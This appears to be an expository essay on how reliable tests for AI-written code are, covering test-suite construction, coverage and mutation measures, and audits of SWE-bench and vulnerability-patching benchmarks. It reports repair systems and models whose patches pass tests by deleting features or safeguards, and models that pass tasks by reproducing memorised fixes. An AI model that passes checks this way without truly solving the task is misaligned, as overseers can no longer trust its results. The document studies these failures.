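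To deal with this, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, chose a small set of wrong programs that fail in different ways. For each problem they made a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, and wrote 1 where the program fails. In their example there are four programs:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
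| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of such a table is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is 3, because B and C are identical. Luo and colleagues keep that many programs and search for a set whose failures overlap as little as possible.

The rank also limits the number of tests needed. A table has as many independent columns as independent rows, and those columns determine the rest. In the example, the third column is the sum of the first two, so tests 1, 2 and 4 determine the result of test 3. If two programs differ anywhere in the table, they differ on at least one of those three tests. A correct program has a row of zeros, so the three tests also catch every wrong program that the full suite catches. Fewer tests may be enough to catch them, as in the example, where tests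 3 and 4 catch all four wrong programs.

This limit applies only to the programs and tests in the table. A new program may fail on an input that none of the official tests resembles. An independent row also doesn't necessarily represent a separate mistake, because one bug can cause different failures depending on the rest of the program.

The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347 wrong programs, selected from more than half a million, for 877 problems. Luo and colleagues excluded programs that failed over 80% of the official tests, which almost any suite would catch. They then had 13 models generate tests by five methods. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method, caught 63% of the wrong programs.

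On a sample of 100 problems, one method's generated tests caught nearly 100% of all the wrong submissions, but the same tests caught only a little over 50% of the wrong programs selected for TC-Bench. The higher figure mostly reflects common mistakes, while the lower one gives rare mistakes as much weight as common ones. Estimating how many of a particular model's wrong programs will pass the tests requires a sample of that model's wrong programs, since its mistakes may differ from those of contestants.

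### When the test is wrong

Each added test could also reject a correct program, because the test's expected output may be wrong. If one test in 1,000 has a wrong expected output and these errors are scattered at random, a suite of 764 tests has a 53% chance of containing at least one. A suite that contains such an error will fail every correct program.

The errors tend to come in clusters, because one faulty reference program can spoil many tests for the same problem. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty programs, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected a date if "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30". Python applies "and" before "or", so the program rejected the 31st of every month, including 31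 December. None of the original tests revealed the mistake. Correct programs would have failed if EvalPlus had used this program for its expected outputs, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all the references first.

Tests are much less reliable if a model has to supply the expected outputs itself. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a test counted as valid only if eight correct programs all passed it. When a model wrote both the input and the output, between 23% and 42% of the tests were valid, depending on the model. When a correct program supplied the outputs, still only 47% to 78% were valid, because some of the inputs were illegal. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

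The usual safeguard is to check that accepted programs give the same outputs. HardTests takes up to eight human-written programs, looks for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs, and keeps the inputs on which those two agree. AlphaCode used a stricter rule with 30 programs, but many invalid tests still got into CodeContests. Correct programs can agree on an input that breaks the problem's constraints, so agreement doesn't replace a validator.

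Requiring accepted programs to agree also removes some of the best tests, because these programs can contain errors that the official tests missed. If an input exposes such an error in 2% of accepted programs, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 will fail and the input will be thrown out. A time limit can have the same effect, because slow but correct programs may not finish on the largest inputs. Luo and colleagues therefore used only fast programs to validate their tests.

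Stricter filtering removes problems as well as tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 12,275 problems from CodeContests. For each problem, they had a model write ten input generators, took 15 inputs from each, and kept the inputs on which human solutions agreed. They then removed unreliable tests, relabelled or dropped submissions that the new tests contradicted, and discarded problems with too few correct solutions or too many false positives. This left 2,723 problems, or 22%. Chambon and colleagues note that when an accepted program fails a new test, the test, the program's label or the problem itself may be at fault.

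Shi and colleagues had expert contestants check a sample of 600 of their attacks, and the contestants found all of them valid. If the sample was random, the share of invalid attacks is below 0.5% at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. Shi and colleagues also argue that when CodeContests++ rejects a program that the contest site accepted, the program has a hidden error. That may often be true, but the check of the attacks doesn't establish it for the 4% of accepted programs that fail, since nearly all of those already failed the older tests in CodeContests+.

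### Many tests of the same depth

Even when every test in a suite is correct, most of them can be redundant. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) have a single model write 16 programs and 32 tests for each task during training. Their system keeps 16 of the tests, ranking invalid ones last and preferring those whose input and pattern of passes and failures across the 16 programs aren't duplicated by another test.

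By one estimate, k tests provide about as much evidence as k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent tests, where ρ is the average correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.2, 16 tests are equivalent to 4 independent ones, and 32 are equivalent to about 4.4. At that correlation, no number of tests is equivalent to more than 5.

Removing duplicates doesn't add kinds of tests that the model never wrote. Nunez and Najafirad advise the model to start with an input it can reliably work through. This is sensible because the model must also produce the expected output, but it favours short, simple inputs. Their filter can also discard a useful test. If all 16 programs pass a demanding test, its results look the same as an easy test's, even if it would have exposed a bug in a seventeenth program.

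A mistake in copying an array can get through a selection like this. Suppose a program lets the user edit a list of numbers and undo edits. It should save a new copy of the list before each edit. Instead, it overwrites a single backup list each time and adds another reference to that backup to its history. The history has the right length, but every entry is the latest backup.

If the list is [5] and the user changes the number to 6 and then to 7, the first undo correctly brings back 6. The second should bring back 5 but gives 6 again. The program is always right if there are never two undos in a row, because each undo then comes straight after an edit and needs only the latest backup.

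Any number of tests without two undos in a row would pass, even with longer lists, negative numbers or extreme values. To find the error, the tester has to vary the number of undos in a row. A test generator can easily have a setting for that, but only if whoever writes it thinks to add one.

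## Does coverage predict which wrong programs are caught?

Nothing in the results of the undo tests suggested that a kind of test was missing. Testers often look for such gaps by measuring coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Coverage is easy to measure because it requires no expected outputs or collection of wrong programs. But it would not have revealed the gap in the undo tests, because one edit followed by one undo runs both the code that saves the list and the code that restores it.

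### Four measures on one function

Suppose a museum ticket costs 20, or 10 for anyone under 18. Members pay 25% less, and children under 3 get in free. A model writes this function:

```python
def ticket(age, member):
    price = 20
    if age < 18:
        price = 10
    if member:
        price = price - 5
    return price
```

The function has two errors. It takes 5 off every member's ticket, which is right for adults, but a 10-year-old member pays 5 instead of 7.50. It also leaves out the rule for children under 3.

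Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of lines that the tests run. A single test with a 10-year-old member runs every line. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take, where each `if` has one branch for true and one for false. The function's two `if`s make four branches, and the 10-year-old member takes only two of them. An adult member (who pays 15) and a 10-year-old non-member (who pays 10) together take all four. The function gives the right price for both, so it passes a suite with full branch coverage.

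A path is a complete route through the function. This function has four, and covering them all means adding tests for an adult non-member and a 10-year-old member. The function fails on the 10-year-old member. But full path coverage is rarely practical, because 20 such decisions in a row give more than a million paths and a loop can give an unlimited number. Full path coverage can also miss the other error, which affects children under 3, because 10-year-olds are enough to cover both of the children's paths. The function has no line for children under 3, so no measure of its coverage can show that the tests left them out.

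Mutation testing checks whether the tests detect changes to the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on them. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some changes never affect the output, such as replacing `age < 18` with `age <= 17` when ages are whole numbers. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025), which scores tests written by language models, excludes them from the mutation score.

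Each of six mutants makes one change to the ticket function. Two change a price, one from 20 to 21 and the other from 10 to 11. The others replace `<` with `<=`, reverse the membership check, change the minus to a plus, and delete the discount. The two tests with full branch coverage kill five of the six. The `<=` mutant survives because it differs from the original only at age 18. Adding a test for an 18-year-old non-member kills it too and raises the mutation score to 100%. The original function still passes all three tests, despite its two errors.

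### Whose code the tests cover

A benchmark's author has a correct reference program and can measure its coverage instead. A correct ticket function has a branch for children under 3, so full branch coverage requires a test with such a child, and that test exposes the missing rule. The tests can still miss the discount error. Tests with a 2-year-old, a 10-year-old non-member and an adult member cover every branch of the correct function, but a program that let small children in free and took 5 off for every member would pass all three.

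The reference program's coverage doesn't measure code that only the generated program contains. If a model adds the line "if n is 1,000, return 0" to a circle function, the generated program's coverage shows it as a line that no test ran. Measuring that coverage is a useful check on a program that has already passed, but not a reliable one, because a program can multiply its answer by `(n != 1000)` on a line that every test runs.

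A tester can also cover the input space without looking at any code. Three age groups, with and without membership, give six kinds of visitor. One test of each kind exposes both errors in the ticket function. But the tester has to work out the groups from the specification, and one who overlooks the rule for small children will leave the same gap as the model did.

None of these measures reveals the error in the circle problem. The wrong formula, 2^(n−1), fits on one line with one path, so a single test gives full coverage. The first five terms also kill the obvious mutants of both this formula and the correct one, 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4). For example, leaving out C(n,4) gives 7 instead of 8 at n = 4. Mutation testing misses the error because the wrong formula isn't a small change to the correct one.

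### The dispute over suite size

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured the rank correlation between coverage and mutation score. This correlation is 1 if suites with more coverage always kill more mutants and about 0 if there is no relation. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java systems. Each suite had between 3 and 3,000 tests, drawn at random from its system's own suite.

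Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, depending on the system and the kind of coverage. But a larger suite tends to run more code and kill more mutants because it has more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted mutants killed no better than line coverage did.

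At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reported that line coverage predicted mutant kills best among the kinds of coverage they tried. They looked at one suite per project across a large set of projects, which is closer to a developer's situation than comparing many suites for the same program. The two results are compatible, because coverage can distinguish a well-tested project from a poorly tested one even if it does little to distinguish two suites of equal size for the same project.

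Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, question whether researchers should hold test set size fixed. Gopinath and Holmes, who were on opposite sides of the 2014 disagreement, are both co-authors. Developers try to exercise more of the program's behaviour, and the number of tests grows as a result. If aiming for coverage works by making people write more tests, comparing test sets of equal size hides much of the benefit.

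That is a good argument for using coverage to guide test writing, but a weaker one for using it to grade a finished suite. In the database HSQLDB, one of the systems Inozemtseva and Holmes studied, suites with more coverage tended to check the code they ran less closely, killing a smaller share of the mutants in it (a correlation of −0.35).

### From mutants to real faults

Mutants are artificial, so a suite that kills them may still miss the mistakes people make. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared a suite that missed it with the same suite after a developer had added or strengthened one test to expose it. Some faults had more than one such test, so this gave 480 pairs of suites.

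In 258 of the 480 pairs (54%), the test that exposed the fault added no line coverage. The old suite had already run the same lines without failing. The mutation score rose in 362 pairs (75%), including 153 of the 258 where coverage stayed the same. These were well-tested programs with little code left to cover, so new coverage might matter more in a project with few tests.

For 95 of the 357 faults, the exposing tests killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could produce suitable mutants for 32 of these, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. They saw no suitable kind of mutant for the other 63, more than half of which involved a wrong algorithm, as in the circle problem. Another of the 63 faults came from checking whether u or v is zero by testing whether u × v is zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 overflows to 0, so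 the check wrongly finds that one of them is zero.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, then applied the fixed-size comparison to real faults, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 from C programs. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it found the fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 for suites of mixed sizes, and about 0.05 to 0.20 for suites of the same size.

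Low correlations like these are partly due to a mathematical limit, as Chen, Gopinath and colleagues show with a fault in a JavaScript compiler. Of the 6,068 tests in the pool, 23 expose the fault. A random suite with a tenth of the pool has a probability of about 0.9^23, or 9%, of missing all 23, so about 91% of such suites find the fault whatever their mutation score. When a yes-or-no result is that lopsided, its correlation with a bell-shaped score cannot exceed about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, more than half that maximum. This limit does not apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they measured the share of mutants killed rather than whether a suite found one fault.

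Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size, and found a benefit that the correlations don't show. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites improved fault detection by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault. The score counts every mutant equally, so it can change a lot without any change in how many of these few mutants a suite detects.

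Chen, Gopinath and colleagues compared selecting tests for coverage with selecting them for mutants, using the same 231 Java faults. They drew tests at random, kept each one that covered new code or killed a new mutant, and compared the result with a random suite of the same size. Both methods beat random choice. Selecting for coverage did at least as well as selecting for mutants until no test could add coverage, and after that selecting for mutants still helped. Selecting for coverage first and then for mutants worked best. When they shrank suites that already detected a fault, most of those reduced by mutants still detected it, while those reduced by coverage lost much of their ability to detect faults.

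### Which tests reject generated programs?

All these faults come from human programmers. Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison for programs written by models, using HumanEval. Running 764 tests per problem is slow, so they looked for a small selection that would reject nearly as many wrong programs. They started with the original tests and added as few as they could from the large suite to meet one of three goals. The tests had to run the same branches as the full suite, kill the same mutants of the reference program, or reject the same wrong programs written by models. For the third goal, they left out programs written by the model they were about to grade.

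The table shows how many wrong programs each selection caught, out of those that passed the original tests but failed the full suite. The counts follow from the published pass rates for 19 models, each of which wrote one program per problem.

| Goal for the added tests | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's 20 wrong programs | ChatGPT's 16 | All 19 models' 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same branches | 11.3 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
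| Same mutants | 11.4 | 9 | 6 | 26 |
| Same wrong programs by other models | about 14 | 16 | 13 | 95 |
| All three | about 16 | 17 | 13 | 96 |

The original suites had 9.6 tests on average, so they needed fewer than two more per problem to match the full suite's branch coverage. They ran nearly every branch but still missed the 105 wrong programs. Tests chosen for branch coverage caught 18% of those programs. Tests chosen using mutants caught more of the wrong programs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but of the 69 from the other 17 models, they caught 11, while tests chosen for branch coverage caught 12.

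Wrong programs by other models were by far the best guide for choosing tests, presumably because models tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the advantage may come from having two or three more tests per problem, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare against random tests to separate the two effects. Several of the models belong to the same family, so leaving out one still leaves its close relatives. Wrong programs by a newer model that makes different mistakes could pass tests chosen this way.

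### When a model writes the tests

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the earlier studies with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models from 2025 or earlier. The models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

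When the prompt contained the fixed version, coverage was useful for comparing models. Models whose tests covered more branches also tended to kill more mutants, with a Pearson correlation of 0.82, or 0.78 when every suite had ten tests. These figures come from only 13 points, one for each model setting. Suite size doesn't explain the result, because the number of tests had almost no relation to the mutation score.

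Within a single model's output, the correlation between coverage and finding real bugs was usually below 0.2. Each model wrote one suite per method, and Zhao and colleagues compared random groups of 100 methods. The low correlation therefore means that methods with better coverage were not much more likely to have their bugs found. Some bugs may be harder to find than others, so adding coverage to a particular suite could still help.

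When the prompt contained the buggy version, coverage no longer reliably predicted whether the tests would catch the bug. One likely reason is that a model can copy the bug into the expected output. A model that reads the ticket function might write a test that expects a 10-year-old member to pay 5. That test runs the faulty line and adds to the coverage, but it passes despite the bug. Mutation scores don't apply here, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the program and would discard every test that exposes the bug. Anyone who asks a model to test code that may be wrong faces the same problems.

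The same problem affects filters for generated tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes TestGen-LLM, a system at Meta that keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Such tests protect working code against later mistakes, but the filter removes any test that fails because the code is already wrong.

Meta has also tried generating tests that pass on the old version of some code and fail on a proposed change (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*). In the most successful method, a language model works out what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. It then puts those errors into copies of the old code and writes tests that detect them. The system runs these tests on the real change. The errors are still mutants, but ones that this change might plausibly introduce.

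This method found at least one such failure for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 1.6% for ordinary mutation-guided tests, which were written without seeing the change, and 3.6% for tests that only had to build and pass on the old code. When those tests also had to add coverage, the share of them that failed on the change fell by more than half. Becker and colleagues mention earlier evidence that about half of the tests that find simulated bugs add no coverage, which is close to the 54% that Just and colleagues found for real faults.

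Most of these failures are false alarms, because a change is often supposed to alter what the program does. After automatic filtering and human review, the team asked engineers about 41 of the failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed. The method also needs an older version to compare against, which a function written from scratch doesn't have.

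### How to read the two scores

Low coverage means that the tests never run many of the generated program's lines. The program would pass whatever those lines did, so passing is no evidence that they are right. Someone still needs to read them or write tests that reach them. With full coverage, the tests run every line, but the lines may still be wrong for other inputs, and the program may lack lines it needs.

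A mutation score also measures whether the tests would detect an error in the code they run. This matters most in large projects, where a test may run thousands of lines and check almost nothing about the result. Such a suite can have full coverage but kill only the mutants that crash. Tests that compare a function's whole output with the right answer are less prone to this problem, which may be one reason mutants added so little for most of the models on HumanEval.

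A mutation score of 90% doesn't imply a false-positive rate of 10%, because a model's wrong programs, such as 2^(n−1), can be much harder to detect than mutants.

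## Audits of patches that passed a project's own tests

Much of the code that AI systems write consists of patches, which are changes to existing programs. The tests for a patch usually come from the project, and nobody wrote them to catch a particular model's mistakes. To find out how many passing patches are wrong, auditors have read them, run more tests on them, or compared their behaviour with that of the project developers' own fix.

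### Repair by deletion

Systems that fix bugs automatically are older than language models. GenProg, an early one, starts with a program that fails at least one of its tests. It deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the program, tests each variant, and keeps altering the better ones until one passes every test. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined GenProg's patches and those from two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They found that some of the original test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, so a program could print the wrong answer and still pass. For 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had patched, no patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. The researchers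 then looked for correct patches among the rest, and for every incorrect one they had an input that exposed the defect.

| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that really passed | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues built Kali because they found that 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches had the same effect as a single deletion. Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. It did at least as well as the three more elaborate systems.

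Deletion passes the tests when the failing test uses a feature that the other tests hardly touch, because removing the feature also removes the failure. Some of the patches removed features that users wanted, and some opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and added tests that exposed its earlier mistakes. It found no patches, so the better tests kept out the wrong patches but didn't help GenProg find correct ones.

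The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with a second test suite not used during repair. They collected 998 buggy programs that students wrote for six small C assignments. For each assignment, the instructor wrote one suite from the task description, and a tool generated another to cover every branch of a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) repaired programs using the instructor's suite, and the researchers then tested the results with the generated suite.

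The median patch from either system passed 75% of the held-out tests, so at least half of each system's patches were wrong. If a program had already passed most of its tests before the repair, the systems were more likely to break something than to fix it. When Smith and colleagues guided the repair with the held-out tests and evaluated it with the original ones, the patches overfitted far more, even though the held-out tests covered every branch of a correct solution. The repair systems did no worse than the students, whose own fixes also overfitted.

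### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most later audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives language models similar work in much larger programs. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task began as an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, which the developers settled with a pull request, a proposed change that contains the new code and its tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch without seeing the tests, and the harness then runs two groups of them:

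- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check that the patch settles the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The patch passes if every test in both groups passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 that they considered sound, as SWE-bench Verified.

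The person who writes a fix usually also writes its tests, knowing how the fix works. Such tests confirm that this fix does its job and protect it from later changes. They don't have to keep out bad patches on their own, because other developers normally review a change before the project accepts it. SWE-bench, however, uses these tests alone to judge patches written by someone else, who may have solved the problem differently or not at all. The tests can then be too lax, because they cover only the inputs the original developer had in mind, or too strict, because they rely on choices that only that developer made.

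### Passing patches that were wrong

One task is to make seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing data when it fits a curve to points. The project's own test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. One system's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists no longer had the same length. The patch passed the test but fails on data where only x has missing values.

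Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this error by having a language model write extra tests for each task. They ran the new tests on the human fix and on patches that had already passed, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where a patch's results differed from the fix's. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The rate measured this way would be lower for the whole benchmark, because the method detected no errors in the patches that passed on the other 474 tasks.

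UTBoost also found a fault in the harness, which gets test results by parsing the log that the tests print. The harness misread entries that ran over two lines, and in one task it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that had been marked as passing. Including those caught by the new tests, the total was 169.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, although the projects have many more. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran all of the projects' existing tests on patches from three coding systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed the full set.

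Wang, Pradel and Liu next used a tool called PatchDiff, which shows a language model the human fix and the generated patch and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour may still be acceptable, since an issue often leaves details open, so they examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

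One wrong patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. Like many of GenProg's repairs, it removed a safeguard instead of correcting it. This stopped the error, but SymPy would now accept the point (i, 1), which the human fix still rejects.

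*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits, covering patches from the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. It first adds tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. A model then writes patches that look right but are wrong, and the system creates tests to expose them. The stronger suites rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

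*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses an auditing program that tries to write, for each passing patch, a test that the patch fails and the human fix passes. The paper reports that the program succeeded for 26.8% of passing patches, a figure it calculates by subtracting one pass rate from another. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the true share of passing patches is higher than 26.8%.

| Audit | How it looked for errors | Patches covered | Share found wrong |
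|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Ran all the project's tests | Three systems | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Compared with the human fix, read a sample | The same | About 11%, estimated |
| Aleithan and colleagues | Read the patches | 251 from one system | 12.75% |
| UTBoost | Added tests, reviewed differences | 584, on 26 poorly tested tasks | 15.7% |
| SWE-ABS | Added tests for likely mistakes | 11,041 from 30 systems | 19.8% |
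| SWE-Proof | Sought a test to separate patch and human fix | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | 26.8% |

(The figure from Aleithan and colleagues, who read patches from an agent that ran on GPT-4, comes from the review of earlier work in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).)

All these shares are false discovery rates, so they depend on how good the systems were as well as on the tests. They are also higher when auditors search harder for failures or more readily count a difference from the human fix as an error. The 7.8% figure is the best supported, because those patches fail tests that the projects' own developers wrote. The 26.8% figure is the most doubtful, because a reasonable patch counts as wrong if it differs from the human fix on even one odd input.

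### Correct patches that fail

Those audits started from patches that had passed, so they couldn't find correct patches that the tests had rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit that started from failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

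In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the tests import it by name. A patch without a function of that name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one of them, a SymPy pull request had fixed three issues with one function, but the benchmark's description covers only the third. A model that fixes only that issue still fails the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

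The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The selection also made lax tests hard to find, because a task whose tests accept wrong patches looks solved and would rarely have entered the sample.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checked all 500 tasks for over-strict tests and flagged 117 tasks (23%). Over-strict tests were far more common in hard tasks.

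| Estimated time for a person to fix | Tasks flagged | Average solved by the top 30 systems, flagged | Average solved, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over an hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Flagged tasks had much lower scores at every level of difficulty, which suggests that strict tests cause many of the failures. A pass is also weaker evidence of correctness on hard tasks. Both kinds of error therefore make scores least reliable on the tasks where developers most want to tell strong models apart.

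After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built in a similar way. It had withdrawn the recommendation by July 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, and two groups reviewed the suspect tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

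This audit looked for tests that were too lax as well as too strict. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Most of the other faults were overly strict tests or descriptions that left out what the tests required. The two percentages don't measure how many wrong patches passed, because a task with low-coverage tests may have received only correct patches, and wrong patches may have passed in tasks that nobody flagged.

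The best models scored 80.3% on these 731 tasks, which is more than the share of tasks that weren't broken. They must therefore have passed some broken tasks, making up at least 8% of all the tasks by the agents' count and at least 14% by the engineers'. Some of those passes could be incomplete patches that met lax tests. In others, the model may have correctly guessed an unstated requirement.

A model may also pass a project's tests by reproducing a fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter in version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the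 description for at least some tasks. Passing such a task is poor evidence that the model could fix a similar bug in an unfamiliar project.

Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out in a score. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 10 of those and accept 10 incorrect ones. The score is 60%, which matches the true share of correct patches, but 10 of the 60 passing patches are wrong.

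### Patches that stop the crash

Security bugs often come with a very small test suite. The person who reports the bug supplies a proof of concept, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Many benchmarks accept a patch if that input no longer causes a crash. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) studied how reliably this check identifies correct patches. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, each with the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed it.

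| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the project's older tests | Passes the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The last column counts only patches that stopped the crash. Over all the bugs, Opus 4.7 failed the developers' tests about 40% of the time. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, a news report on the research (Pogorelec, 2026), gives this overall figure. The older tests hardly distinguish the patches, probably because they don't check the behaviour closest to the bug.

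A bug in the programming language PHP shows how a wrong patch can pass a project's existing tests. The function `range`, which makes a list of numbers between two values, crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because it tried to read both values as text. The developers corrected the rule for recognising text. A more defensive patch raises an error unless both values really are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by turning the text into a number. The developers' new test checks that case.

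A good patch can also fail the developers' tests. In a case from the web framework Fiber, a model fixed the bug properly and then updated a test file to match. The developers' test changed the same file, so the harness couldn't apply the test and recorded a failure. Such clashes occurred in about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected files before adding the developers' tests.

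In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked patches with many more inputs. They picked 213 bugs in C and C++ whose cause lies outside the functions that were running at the moment of the crash. For each bug, they generated one set of inputs that crash the original program but not the properly fixed one, and a second set of harmless inputs. The patched program must give the same results as the fixed one on the harmless inputs and pass the unit tests that the fixed one passes.

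Across 11 AI systems, 83.1% of patches on average stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed all the checks. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97.2% and 59.2%, so 39% of its crash-stopping patches failed at least one check. That share is probably higher than it would be for security bugs in general, because Shen and colleagues chose bugs that a patch at the site of the crash is unlikely to fix.

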